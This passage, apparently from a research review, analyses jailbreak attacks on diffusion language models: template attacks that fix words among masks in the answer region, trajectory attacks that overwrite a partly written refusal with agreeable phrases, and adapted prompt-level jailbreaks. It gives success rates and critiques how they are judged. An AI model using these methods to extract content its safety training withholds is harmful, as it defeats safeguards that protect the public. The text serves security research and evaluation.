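Zhang and colleagues found that fixing words in several places worked better than fixing only the opening. When they fixed only the opening, the model often began by agreeing and then refused. Its predictions for the middle and end of the answer still favoured end-of-sequence tokens, as they do in a short refusal. When they spread connectors through the answer, the model continued to the end.

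PAD stands for "parallel decoding", but filling many positions at once does not seem to help it. When the researchers cut the number of steps so that the model filled eight tokens in each, success fell by up to 10 per cent. Bach and colleagues still obtained harmful answers with one token per step. PAD exploits the model's use of fixed words later in the answer, which works however many tokens the model fills per step.

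### Frames chosen or built for each request

Fixed frames work much less well on LLaDA2.0-mini, a newer model. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an attack that searches for a suitable structure. The attack keeps a library of patterns, each of which records the type of text, the number of gaps and the role of each gap, but no wording. For requests about bicycle repair, one pattern might be a worked example with gaps for the fault, the tool and the result.

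For each request, one language model turns a pattern into a template, the target model fills it, and another language model scores the result. Successful structures join the library and become available for later requests. The search has to divide its attempts between patterns that have done well and patterns it has barely tried. It does this with a standard rule called the upper confidence bound, which gives each pattern a priority:

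$$\text{priority} = m + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

Here m is the pattern's average score so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, t is the total number of attempts, and α sets how strongly the rule favours untested patterns. Suppose α is 0.5 and the search has made 20 attempts. A pattern with an average of 0.7 over ten tries gets a priority of about 1.09. A pattern with an average of 0.5 over two tries gets about 1.37, so the search tries it next despite its lower average.

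Ma and colleagues tested MaskForge, DIJA and PAD on five models and three benchmarks (HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT), using the same judge throughout. On average, MaskForge succeeded on 79.3 per cent of requests and DIJA on 67.4 per cent. The table breaks the averages down by model.

| Model | Request alone | PAD | DIJA | MaskForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 9.9% | 66.5% | 76.3% | 85.3% |
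| LLaDA-1.5 | 9.3% | 65.6% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 6.5% | 20.4% | 27.5% | 78.0% |
| Dream | 2.9% | 72.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| MMaDA | 65.0% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 72.3% |

Most of MaskForge's lead comes from LLaDA2.0-mini. Without that model, MaskForge would average 79.7 per cent and DIJA 77.4. On MMaDA, MaskForge does worse than both older attacks, and its success rate on the StrongREJECT requests is 75.0 per cent, slightly below the 75.7 per cent for asking directly. MMaDA is a poor test of any attack because it complies with most of these requests without one.

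A difference of two points is also within the noise, since Ma and colleagues report 81.0 per cent for LLaDA-1.5 on JailbreakBench in their main results and 68.6 per cent for the complete attack in a later comparison. On LLaDA2.0-mini, however, the lead is about 50 points on every benchmark. Ma and colleagues suggest that its developers removed the particular weaknesses that fixed templates rely on, but that other structures still work. They have not tested that explanation directly, but the result shows that a model can resist the known templates and still be vulnerable to the method.

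#### Transfer to new requests

To test whether the library had merely memorised its targets, Ma and colleagues froze it and applied it to 100 requests from AdvBench. For each request they retrieved the five patterns whose descriptions best matched it. The average success rate was 88.2 per cent, ranging from 74 per cent on LLaDA2.0-mini to 98 per cent on MMaDA. PAD reached 52.8 per cent on the same requests and DIJA 50.6 per cent. When the researchers instead drew patterns at random from the right subject category, the rate was 69.4 per cent.

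If a single success among the five patterns is enough, the 88.2 per cent figure could be much higher than the success rate of a typical pattern. Five patterns that each worked independently 35 per cent of the time would produce about the same figure. The result would still be serious, since an attacker can make five attempts.

The transfer suggests that the models share a weakness. The patterns worked on all five models, even though they contain no wording from earlier requests and nobody adjusted them to AdvBench. DIJA's generic frames also succeeded on the programming models, which supports this. The common cause may be the one discussed in the previous section, that all these models learned to complete text around fixed words and their safety training did little to change this.

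The evidence is weaker than five independent confirmations, because three of the models belong to the LLaDA family. The AdvBench test also changes the requests but not the models, so the library could contain some patterns that suit Dream and others that suit LLaDA. Learning patterns on one model and testing them on another would better show whether they transfer. Ma and colleagues say that libraries built against one open model also work on others without retraining.

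DIJA requires control over the answer region, which a company can withhold from its customers. Ma and colleagues claim that MaskForge needs only an ordinary chat interface with structured output, a feature that lets customers specify the fields a model must fill. They name Mercury 2 as a system with this feature. In their main experiments, however, they placed templates directly in the answer regions of open models. The success rates from these experiments therefore do not measure how well the attack would work through a commercial interface, where the company's software controls how the fields reach the model.

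#### Templates made from finished answers

*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) fits the template even more closely to the request. Its attack, RMT-Jailbreak, starts with a harmful answer that an existing jailbreak has extracted from an autoregressive model. Software masks most of the words at regular intervals, and a second model masks any openly harmful words that remain. This leaves scattered ordinary words from a complete answer to the same request, and the target diffusion model fills the gaps.

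RMT-Jailbreak's success rates were 61.3 to 76.5 per cent on HarmBench and 77 to 84 per cent on JailbreakBench across LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5, Dream and MMaDA. Its average StrongREJECT scores were 56.7 to 70.4. All twelve results are higher than those Gan and colleagues list for DIJA. But their DIJA figures for HarmBench and StrongREJECT are identical to those Wen and colleagues published, so only the JailbreakBench comparison appears to be new. RMT-Jailbreak leads by 5 to 12 points on that benchmark. Although it succeeds more often, GPT-4o did not rate its outputs as more harmful on average. Their mean harm scores on JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT are the same as DIJA's or slightly lower.

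The attack's success depends heavily on the quality of the original answer. RMT-Jailbreak succeeded against LLaDA on 76.0 per cent of HarmBench requests when it used answers that the jailbreak AutoDAN had extracted from the autoregressive model Mistral-7B, but on only 41.3 per cent when the answers came from another attack on the same model. If the first model refuses or gives a weak answer, the scattered words taken from it presumably contain little useful information.

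An attacker who uses this method already has a harmful answer before using the diffusion model, so the practical gain is doubtful unless the target model can add information that the source lacks. RMT-Jailbreak is more valuable as a measurement of how few words a model needs to rebuild content that its developers trained it to withhold.

### The number and position of the masks

Template attacks work less well when the gaps in the template are too short or too long. Wen and colleagues gave every gap the same length and varied that length. With gaps of ten tokens, the attack had limited success on all four models because they had no space for a substantial answer. With gaps of fifty, success and harm scores often declined because the models padded their answers with irrelevant or meaningless text.

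Wen and colleagues also kept the total number of masks constant and divided it into different numbers of gaps. For LLaDA on HarmBench, the classifier rate was 31.5 per cent with one gap, 55.5 per cent with a few, and 43.5 per cent with ten. The 55.5 per cent figure matches the main result for DIJA, whose templates had no fixed total, so they may have reused it. The lower rates for one gap and ten gaps do not depend on that figure. A company could weaken the attack by allowing customers only one gap per answer, but the rate would still be almost twice that of a direct request.

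PAD's results show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared three numbers of connectors, and the largest gave lower success than the middle one on all four models. The best number according to their text differs from the best one in their table.

Studies seem at first to disagree about whether masking more words makes an attack more successful. In MaskForge, the average success rate over four models on JailbreakBench rose from 62.0 per cent with 10 per cent of the template masked to 78.8 per cent with 90 per cent masked. Gan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they masked parts of a harmful answer: LLaDA produced harmful content for 97.75 per cent of HarmBench requests at 30 per cent masking and 85.5 per cent at 90 per cent masking.

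The results probably conflict because the two kinds of template have different visible words. MaskForge's visible words form a harmless frame, so masking more of the template leaves more room for harmful content. Gan and colleagues started from text that was already harmful, so masking more of it in this first experiment removed information. At 30 per cent masking, the judge can still read most of the harmful answer whatever the model writes in the gaps, so the result at that level is weak evidence of what the model itself contributed.

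#### Scattered or continuous gaps

Gan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about position. They masked the same proportion of each answer either in long continuous stretches or at regular intervals. The two versions below illustrate the difference, each keeping four of the twenty words in this omelette recipe: "Beat three eggs with salt, melt butter in a pan, pour in the eggs, and fold the omelette once set."

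| Masking | Visible words | Greatest distance from a masked word to a visible one |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Beat three eggs with | 16 places |
| Scattered | salt, pan, and, set | 4 places |

In the first version, the model has only the beginning of the sentence to guide it. In the second, every gap is close to a fixed word, and "pan" and "set" together suggest the later stages of cooking.

When 80 per cent of each answer was masked for LLaDA, scattered masks raised success over continuous masks by 58.3 points on HarmBench and 18.0 points on JailbreakBench, and raised the StrongREJECT score by 60.4. If scattered masking performed as it did in the main results, continuous masking would have scored about 17.7 per cent on HarmBench, the same rate that Gan and colleagues list for a direct request. The attack's entire effect on that benchmark would then come from the position of the visible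 words. The same subtraction gives 62 per cent on JailbreakBench, far above the 11 per cent for direct requests, so continuous masking is not safe in general.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different experiment. They kept the connectors at fixed places near the start of the answer region and lengthened the region from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Success rates fell from 66–94 per cent to 30–66 per cent, depending on the model. With connectors spaced across the whole region, length made little difference to the instruction-tuned models. In most failures, the models began coherently and then repeated themselves until the space ran out, rather than refusing.

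DIJA's results fit this pattern, since a single block of masks without a frame worked no better than a direct request. Three research teams using different methods have found that fixed words have the most influence on the gaps close to them. But Gan and colleagues tested only LLaDA, and none of the experiments shows whether scattered words work by suppressing refusal or by keeping a long answer on its subject. The repetition in Zhang and colleagues' failures suggests that the second effect accounts for at least some of the difference.

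Comparisons between attacks are less certain than comparisons within a single attack. Gan and colleagues chose their masking rate to match DIJA's, which they measured at 78.9 per cent on HarmBench. Wen and colleagues report a mean of 62.1 per cent for their own DIJA templates on the same benchmark. Different template writers or counting methods could explain the difference, but the two attacks may not have shown the model equal amounts of text.

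### What the success rates measure

The published evidence comes from a small field. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey of attacks that involve diffusion models, list only four papers in which a diffusion language model is the target. The research teams use different judges and sometimes different requests, so the same attack can have very different success rates:

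| Attack, model and benchmark | Original paper | Ma and colleagues | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIJA, LLaDA, HarmBench | 55.5–60.0% | 75.8% | reused from the original |
| DIJA, LLaDA, JailbreakBench | 81.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| PAD, LLaDA, AdvBench | 86% | 56.0% | not tested |
| PAD, MMaDA, AdvBench | 97% | 76.0% | not tested |

DIJA does better on JailbreakBench than on HarmBench in the original paper, but the reverse is true in Ma and colleagues' tests. Ma and colleagues gave one large Qwen model the same judging instructions for every benchmark and used only 200 of HarmBench's requests. Gan and colleagues used Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, for JailbreakBench. All of the papers show a large rise over direct requests, but an attack's rank and exact percentage in one paper can't be assumed to hold in another.

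MaskForge's advantage may also depend partly on its judge. A small Qwen model scores each attempt during the search, and a larger Qwen model with similar instructions judges the final result. The search therefore favours patterns that this kind of judge rates as harmful, whereas DIJA and PAD do not adjust their templates to a judge's scores. Ma and colleagues checked the final judge against the small Qwen model and found that the two agreed to within a few percentage points, but related models could share the same errors.

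Wen and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, against two human raters who scored 100 DIJA answers. Each rater agreed with GPT-4o about whether an answer was harmful in at least 93 per cent of cases. This comparison counted scores of 3 and above as harmful, although their definition of a successful jailbreak requires a 5. The raw scores also correlated closely, at 0.90 and 0.92. These results support GPT-4o's harm scores but don't validate the separate classifiers that produced the success rates.

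Papers also differ in how they treat warnings. Some of the PAD answers that Zhang and colleagues present as successful first comply and then add that the activity is illegal or unethical. Wen and colleagues count "illegal" and "unethical" as refusal terms in their keyword judging, so the same answer could be a success in one paper and a failure in the other.

None of these judges establishes whether the instructions in an answer would work. A model that fills "boil the peel for [MASK] minutes" with the wrong number still produces a fluent and relevant sentence, and an equally confident error in a harmful template could receive the highest score. The mean harm scores penalise vague answers, but GPT-4o and Qwen judge only the text, and nobody tests the procedure. The success rates therefore measure how often the safety training fails to prevent an answer that looks harmful, which can be more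 often than the model gives dangerous help.

That distinction matters less for deceptive text. A false news report or a fraudulent letter does not have to be accurate to do harm, only plausible, and these models are trained to produce plausible completions. Template attacks might therefore be especially effective for misinformation, but there are no figures to test this. The benchmarks include requests for deceptive content, and Ma and colleagues label some of their patterns as suitable for misinformation, but the main results of all four attack papers average requests for deceptive content with those for weapons, malware and harassment.

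## Attacks that alter the answer during unmasking

A template attack places its words in the answer region before decoding starts. A trajectory attack changes the unfinished answer between two denoising steps, after the model has begun writing. Jeung and colleagues describe DIJA, a template attack, as equivalent to joining the denoising process after several steps. But a trajectory attack usually begins after the model has started to refuse, so it tests how well a partly written refusal holds.

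### No record of who wrote a token

Nothing in the answer region marks which tokens the model chose and which were inserted. Suppose the model that declines recipes receives the row "Mix the flour with [MASK]". It makes the same prediction for the mask whether it chose "flour" itself two steps earlier or a user typed the word in, because the input is identical in both cases.

Singh argues that masked diffusion models have no mechanism for verifying that committed tokens are their own. At most, a token's low probability under the model could suggest that it came from outside. The decoding software could record what the model predicted, but rejecting every other token would also block words that users deliberately supply for infilling.

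Experiments can still show how much inserted text it takes to displace a refusal and what the model does when inserted text contradicts a refusal it has already begun.

### A few words from a harmful answer

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much text it takes to steer a model towards a harmful answer. They define "priming vulnerability" as a model's tendency to continue towards a harmful answer once words that favour one appear at an intermediate step. Their test, the anchoring attack, replaces all the model's predictions at a chosen step with a harmful answer written in advance. The decoding software then masks most of that answer again, as it would the model's own predictions, and the model continues from the few words left visible.

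If the harmless answer is "Mix the flour with milk and fry the batter", an intervention at step 2 might leave only "milk" and "batter" in place, and the model would write the rest.

Yamabe and Sakuma used 128 steps for 128-token answers, so the number of words left visible roughly matches the step at which they intervened. The table shows success rates on the 100 JailbreakBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o.

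| Step of intervention | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 35.0% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 62.0% | 94.7% |
| 16 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 98.3% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 99.0% |

MMaDA complies so often without an attack that its results add little. For LLaDA at step 1, the paper's text gives 21 per cent, but its table gives 17.3. The table's figure is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so the higher number may come from a single run. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that one affirmative token steers the entire generation. This overstates the result, because about four in five of LLaDA's answers were still harmless.

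The early steps provide the best evidence about the model because it writes nearly all of the answer itself, 127 of the 128 tokens at step 1. At step 32, the attacker supplies a quarter of the finished answer, and the judge reads that quarter too.

The rise with later steps also has two possible causes, because a later intervention both adds more harmful words and erases more of the refusal. The paper defines the intervention so that the whole answer region at that moment comes from the harmful text, which removes any refusal words the model had already committed.

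#### Which words weaken a refusal

In a separate test, Yamabe and Sakuma put a single word in the middle of an otherwise masked answer and added up the probabilities LLaDA gave nine refusal phrases. Words that signal agreement or a further step in a list lowered the total substantially. Openly harmful words did not consistently lower it, and some irrelevant words, such as "mountain", also lowered it.

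Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that harmful words often appear in refusals, which tend to name what the model is refusing to discuss, whereas "mountain" rarely appears in them. If so, the model's tendency to refuse depends partly on whether the visible words could belong to a refusal. The test used only one request and one position, but its result is consistent with those for PAD, whose connectors are harmless. In their own runs, PAD succeeded on 67.3 per cent of requests to LLaDA, about the same as anchoring at step 8 with words from a harmful answer.

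They then repeated the measurement with the anchoring attack on the JailbreakBench requests. By step 4, the probability of a refusal phrase had fallen almost to zero in all three models, yet more than half of LLaDA's answers at that step were not harmful. LLaDA may have refused some requests in other words or returned to a refusal later, and other answers may have been too vague or confused for the judge to count as harmful. A low refusal probability at one step is therefore a poor predictor of the final answer.

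### Priming through the prompt alone

The anchoring attack requires control over the unfinished answer. Yamabe and Sakuma also tested a prompt-level jailbreak, in which the attacker can change only the request. They adapted GCG, an existing method for autoregressive models. GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes a chosen harmful answer more probable when added to the request. The search uses gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect that probability.

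In a masked diffusion model, the same answer can emerge along a vast number of paths, depending on which positions the software masks again at each step. Calculating the probability exactly would mean adding up all of them. Yamabe and Sakuma avoid this by looking only at the first pass, when every position is still masked. They justify the shortcut with a lower bound:

$$\log P(r) \geq \frac{1}{T}\,\log P_1(r)$$

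P(r) is the probability that generation ends in answer r, P₁(r) is the probability of r in the first pass, and T is the number of steps. The bound assumes that the model never assigns the answer a lower probability after part of it is in place than it did at the start. Measurements on all three models supported this assumption.

The factor 1/T appears to be a mistake. If a two-word answer is written in two steps and each word has a probability of 0.5 regardless of the other, P and P₁ are both 0.25, but the formula would require P to be at least 0.5. Without the factor, the two sides are equal in this example. The factor doesn't affect the attack, because a string that raises P₁ raises the right-hand side with or without it.

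For comparison, Yamabe and Sakuma also ran GCG with the probability estimated from random samples of the possible paths.

| Method | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 2.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| GCG with sampled paths | 20.0% | 12.5% | 85.3% |
| GCG on the first pass only | 58.0% | 49.5% | 92.7% |

The first-pass version also cut the time per request from more than four hours to 12–18 minutes. Its success suggests that changes to the first predictions carry through to the finished answer, as the priming account implies. But this is weaker evidence than the anchoring results, because GCG also works on autoregressive models. The added string also stays in the prompt at every later step, so it could be influencing the whole generation rather than only the start.

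### Undoing a refusal and suggesting compliance

Singh's TrajHijack attack separates the two effects that the anchoring attack combines. After the model has begun to refuse, the attack turns the opening of the answer back into masks and writes a short phrase of agreement there. Generation then continues normally. The attacker doesn't need to have a harmful answer in advance.

Singh tested each part alone on LLaDA with 159 HarmBench requests, counting scores of 4 and 5 out of 5 as successes:

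| Intervention | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Clear the opening only | 4.4% |
| Write the agreeable phrase only | 5.7% |
| Both | 76.1% |

An earlier version of the paper gave zero for each part alone, on 50 requests with shorter answers.

Clearing the opening fails because, as described earlier, the model simply refuses again. The attacker has supplied nothing that points elsewhere.

Singh attributes the failure of the phrase alone to later words of the refusal, which stay in place and contradict it. Suppose the recipe-declining model has committed "I'm sorry, but I can't share recipes because I don't give cooking advice." If someone overwrites the first half with "Pancakes are easy to make", the answer still contains "because I don't give cooking advice". The model then has to fill the remaining gaps to fit both the new opening and the rest of the refusal, and it nearly always continues the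 refusal.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The inserted phrase could be longer than the average number of refusal tokens that LLaDA had committed, so it should often have covered the apology. Words that Singh did not count as refusals, such as the end of "I can't assist with that", may have survived and had the same effect.

Zhang and colleagues' test of an opening phrase supports the idea that leftover text matters. With no refusal already in place, the phrase succeeded against LLaDA-Instruct 70 per cent of the time, far above the 5.7 per cent, although the requests and judges differ. The model cannot check where an inserted phrase came from, but the phrase seems to work when the rest of the answer is compatible with it and to fail when the answer already contains a refusal.

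Even after both changes, LLaDA sometimes recovered. In one case Singh describes, the model was asked to claim that cigarettes are harmless, but it refused immediately after the inserted words and added that smoking damages health.

TrajHijack's success rate on 50 requests stayed between 82 and 92 per cent whether Singh intervened near the beginning or three-quarters of the way through. TrajHijack inserts about the same amount of text at any step, whereas the anchoring attack leaves more harmful words in place at later steps. The steep rise that Yamabe and Sakuma found is therefore probably due to the amount of inserted text rather than the timing.

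Singh also found that the model's average confidence at the start of the answer rose from 62 to 92 per cent once the phrase was in place, and interpreted this as confident compliance. But the phrase occupies most of the measured positions, so the model may have been reproducing words it had already been given.

### Results by model, answer length and subject

TrajHijack succeeded against Dream on 81.8 per cent of the same HarmBench requests, slightly more than against LLaDA. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version gives a range of 74 to 82 per cent for three models, so the rate for the third, LLaDA-1.5, is about 74 per cent. Singh describes these three as all the publicly available safety-tuned models of this kind, although Wen and colleagues also count MMaDA as safety-aligned.

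Longer answers weakened the attack on LLaDA but hardly affected Dream. These results are for 50 requests:

| Answer length in tokens | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94% | 90% |
| 128 | 84% | not listed |
| 256 | 78% | 90% |
| 512 | 52% | 84% |

Most of LLaDA's decline comes from answers that comply partly or poorly, rather than from renewed refusals. The share of answers scoring exactly 3 rose from 2 per cent at 64 tokens to 34 per cent at 512. Singh attributes the decline to the inserted phrase making up a smaller share of longer answers. That would match PAD's results, in which words near the start had less influence over a longer region.

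Dream's stability is harder to explain, and neither of the two proposed explanations has been tested on its own. Singh first suggested that Dream has a sharper boundary between refusing and complying. The revised paper proposes instead that Dream commits fewer refusal words, which leaves more neutral text to support the inserted phrase. It presents the stable rates as a confirmed prediction of this explanation, but the earlier version had already reported the same rates.

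Success on LLaDA also varied by subject and was lowest for chemical and biological requests, at 42.1 per cent (8 of 19). The other categories ranged from 75.8 per cent for cybercrime to 85.2 per cent for misinformation. Singh thinks LLaDA's developers probably trained it more heavily against chemical and biological requests. The model may also know less about these subjects and so write answers too vague to score a 4. Misinformation may have ranked highest because plausible falsehoods are easy to obtain, but it led harassment and other illegal activity by only about four points.

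### Gradient optimisation made the attack worse

Singh thought optimisation might improve the attack. Gradients are difficult to use across several denoising steps because a small change in a token's probability usually doesn't change which token is chosen. Singh therefore used Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each choice with a weighted mixture of tokens, to search for adjustments to the model's scores that would favour compliance.

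On the 159 requests, success fell from 76.1 to 41.5 per cent. On the 50-request subset with short answers, it fell from 94 per cent to 72 per cent with the best variant and 24 per cent with the worst. The optimised attack still prevented most refusals (82.4 per cent of answers on the full set scored at least 3), but the text became incoherent. The adjustments changed 94 per cent of the tokens in the original answer, compared with 65 per cent for the plain attack.

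Singh's earlier version concludes that the weakness is so basic that sophisticated methods are counterproductive. The ICML abstract limits the finding to one design, which applies the same adjustments at every step. The narrower claim is safer, because a badly chosen optimisation can fail on any model. Gradients also helped Yamabe and Sakuma considerably, perhaps because their search produced actual tokens for the prompt and did not alter the model's predictions.

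### How reliable the TrajHijack figures are

All the TrajHijack results come from a single author, Singh, and depend on language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the key results and gave the same score in 74 to 98 per cent of cases, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.44 and 0.79. If two judges each call 90 per cent of answers harmful, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance, so actual agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.44.

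Success rates were higher when Gemini scored the answers than when Claude did, which Singh takes as evidence that the published figures are conservative. Gemini could equally be counting too many answers as successes, and only human ratings could show which explanation is right. The success rate also depends on the threshold. Of LLaDA's 159 answers, 99 scored a 5 and 22 scored a 4, so the rate would be 62.3 per cent under Wen and colleagues' stricter rule, which counts only 5s.

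A larger problem is that the paper reports two very different success rates for what seems to be the same attack. In the main result, an opening phrase that names the subject of the request succeeded 76.1 per cent of the time. In a later comparison of five kinds of opening on all 159 requests, phrases of this type succeeded only 27.7 per cent of the time, while a generic phrase of agreement reached about 95 per cent. Singh does not explain the difference between 76.1 and 27.7 per cent. The ICML abstract repeats the 76.1 per cent and gives 92 to 98 per cent for the generic phrase across models, but omits the 27.7 per cent.

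If 27.7 per cent is correct, the optimised attack's 41.5 per cent is an improvement on the full set, although the results on 50 requests still show the opposite. The conclusion that the attack needs both parts is more certain, since even 27.7 per cent is well above what either part achieved alone.

In the ICML abstract, Singh also narrows the claim to have made the first trajectory attack, now claiming only the first that needs no gradients and breaks the rule that committed tokens stay committed. Singh says Yamabe and Sakuma's work differs because it follows the masking schedule and requires GCG, but their anchoring attack uses no gradients. It keeps the number of masks on schedule but, like Singh's attack, discards words that the model had committed.

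### Models that can revise their own words

These attacks also rely on the inserted words staying in place, but newer models may change them. *Targeted Remasking* (Yao, 2026) reports that LLaDA2.1 can replace committed tokens that it identifies as probable errors. *Don't Settle Too Early* introduces RemeDi, a model that gives each token a confidence score and turns low-scoring ones back into masks.

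Either ability could remove an inserted phrase that clashes with the rest of the answer. But it could also remove what is left of a refusal once harmful text surrounds it, because the model checks whether each word fits its context, not whether the answer is harmful.

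## How these attacks differ from prompt-level jailbreaks

A prompt-level jailbreak leaves the model to write the whole answer, so anyone with a chat window can try one, but template and trajectory attacks require the attacker to have control over the answer.

Researchers usually compare mask attacks with four older methods. AIM is a fixed role-play script that the attacker wraps around the request. GCG, described in the previous section, adds a string of tokens found by gradient search. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request repeatedly in response to the target model's answers. ReNeLLM rewords the request and places it inside a larger task, such as a table to complete. The table below also includes context nesting, a simpler relative of ReNeLLM, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of an autoregressive model's answer.

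| Attack | What the attacker controls | Wording of the harmful request | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, ReNeLLM | the request | reworded | a chat window |
| AIM, context nesting | the text around the request | unchanged | a chat window |
| GCG | a string added to the request | unchanged | the model's weights, to find the string |
| Prefilling | the opening of the answer | unchanged | the weights, or a service that continues an unfinished answer |
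| Template attacks | masks and fixed words in the answer region | unchanged | the weights, or a service that accepts masks |
| Trajectory attacks | the unfinished answer between denoising steps | unchanged | the weights, or a service that lets users edit the answer during decoding |

Wen and colleagues' DIJA leaves the harmful request undisguised, but some prompt-level jailbreaks do too, so this does not set mask attacks apart. A company that screens incoming requests should recognise DIJA's undisguised ones more easily than ReNeLLM's reworded ones, although screening can't stop an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware.

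Researchers disagree about how much access DIJA requires. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as white-box, meaning it needs control over the model's internals, while Singh calls it black-box. Neither label fits well, because DIJA needs no weights or gradients but does need software that accepts text with masks placed among fixed words and lets the model fill in the masks.

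### How well prompt-level attacks carry over

Wen and colleagues ran the four older methods on the same diffusion models as DIJA. These are the classifier-judged success rates on JailbreakBench, with DIJA's templates written by the small Qwen model:

| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | MMaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| AIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
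| GCG | 12.0% | 15.0% | 5.2% | 38.5% |
| PAIR | 29.0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 80.0% | 76.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% |
| DIJA | 81.0% | 79.0% | 90.0% | 79.0% |

DIJA beats ReNeLLM by 1 percentage point on LLaDA and by 78.5 points on Dream. On this benchmark, controlling the answer region therefore gains an attacker little against LLaDA, but it accounts for most of DIJA's success against Dream.

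The other benchmarks show the same contrast less sharply. On HarmBench, PAIR is the best prompt-level attack on LLaDA, at 43.6 per cent against DIJA's 55.5, but it reaches only 1.5 per cent on Dream. ReNeLLM's StrongREJECT score is 57.4 on LLaDA, close to DIJA's 60.8, but only 14.5 on Dream, where DIJA scores 49.8.

On JailbreakBench, 82.7 per cent of Dream's answers to ReNeLLM prompts contained no refusal phrase, but the classifier judged only 11.5 per cent of the answers harmful. Dream may have completed the task surrounding the harmful request with harmless or empty content. It would have less freedom to do that with DIJA, because the attack's fixed words already tie the answer to the subject of the request.

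AIM sometimes did worse than no attack. On HarmBench, it cut LLaDA's classifier rate from 17.7 per cent to zero and the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 49.8 to 4.8 per cent. The AIM script dates from 2023 or earlier, so LLaDA's training data may have included refusals of similar prompts. MMaDA also produced less harmful content under ReNeLLM than when asked directly, possibly because it failed to follow the more complicated task.

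#### A different judge removes the gap on Dream

Gan and colleagues report a very different result for ReNeLLM on Dream. With Llama Guard 4 as the judge, ReNeLLM succeeded on 74.0 per cent of JailbreakBench requests, the same rate as DIJA. On LLaDA it succeeded on 78.0 per cent, eight percentage points more than DIJA.

Wen and colleagues' other measurements favour the lower figure. GPT-4o gave the answers ReNeLLM drew from Dream a mean harm score of 2.5 out of 5, so at most 37.5 per cent of them could have scored a 5, and only if all the others scored 1. Gan and colleagues print the same 2.5 beside their 74.0 per cent, so they probably copied the score from the earlier paper. Llama Guard may count an answer as unsafe for discussing a harmful subject, even when the answer gives little help. The size of DIJA's advantage on Dream will remain uncertain until human raters score the same answers.

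PAIR's success rate also varies between teams. For LLaDA-1.5 on JailbreakBench, Wen and colleagues report 39 per cent, He and colleagues 16 per cent, and Gan and colleagues 13 per cent. The rate depends on which model rewords the prompt and how many attempts it gets, so a low figure may reflect a weak rewording model or too few attempts as much as the target's resistance.

### Does denoising suppress harmful answers?

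Wen et al. also tried AIM and PAIR on two autoregressive models and concluded that diffusion models resist such attacks about as well as autoregressive models do. He et al. go further and argue that step-by-step denoising itself protects a model against jailbreaks designed for autoregressive ones.

The prompt-level attack GCG succeeded on 16 per cent of JailbreakBench requests against LLaDA-1.5, whereas earlier work had reported about 50 per cent for Llama-3-8B. To make the comparison fair, LLaDA-1.5 was forced to fill in its answer from left to right. Its early predictions sometimes contained agreeable words that were later replaced by a refusal.

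He et al. then measured this drift. At each denoising step, they sampled several answers and checked them against a list of safety-related phrases. The "safety distance" D is the share of answers that contain none of these phrases. Under GCG, the average distance over 100 prompts fell as denoising went on.

To explain the fall, they assume that each step multiplies the distance by a factor α below 1, or reduces it further. After n steps this gives

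$$D_{\text{final}} \leq D_{\text{start}} \cdot \alpha_1 \cdot \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_n$$

With a starting distance of 0.8 and 32 steps at α = 0.9, the final distance is at most about 0.03, so nearly every answer would contain a safety phrase. At α = 0.99, the limit is about 0.58, which offers little protection. The inequality follows directly from the assumption, which He and colleagues support with measurements and an analogy to thermodynamics but don't derive from how the models work.

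Yamabe and Sakuma's anchoring attack is a counterexample. Leaving a few harmful words in place at an early step usually led to a harmful answer, even though the model had most of its steps left to suppress them. Denoising may remove harmful predictions that are still provisional, but it seems to build on harmful words once they are committed.

Safety distance could also fall simply because the predicted text becomes readable. Early predictions are often garbled, so a phrase of several words is less likely to appear intact, even when the model will go on to refuse. Measuring safety distance on direct requests that the model refuses would show how much of the fall this explains.

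GCG's poor result may be due more to GCG than to diffusion. After Yamabe and Sakuma adapted it to target the first denoising pass, it reached 49.5 per cent on LLaDA-1.5, about the same as the figure for Llama-3-8B.

He and colleagues also found that PAIR, ReNeLLM and AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that learns new strategies as it goes, worked less well on the diffusion models than on GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is much more capable and may give fuller answers once a jailbreak gets past its refusals. A better comparison would be between Dream and the autoregressive model its developers started from.

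### Nesting a request in a wider task

ReNeLLM was the exception in these measurements, with a safety distance that stayed high from the first step to the last. To find out why, He and colleagues removed the nesting and kept only the rewording. The success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 63 to 9 per cent on LLaDA and from 64 to 10 per cent on LLaDA-1.5. Direct requests had succeeded 15 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively, so rewording alone did not raise the success rate on either model.

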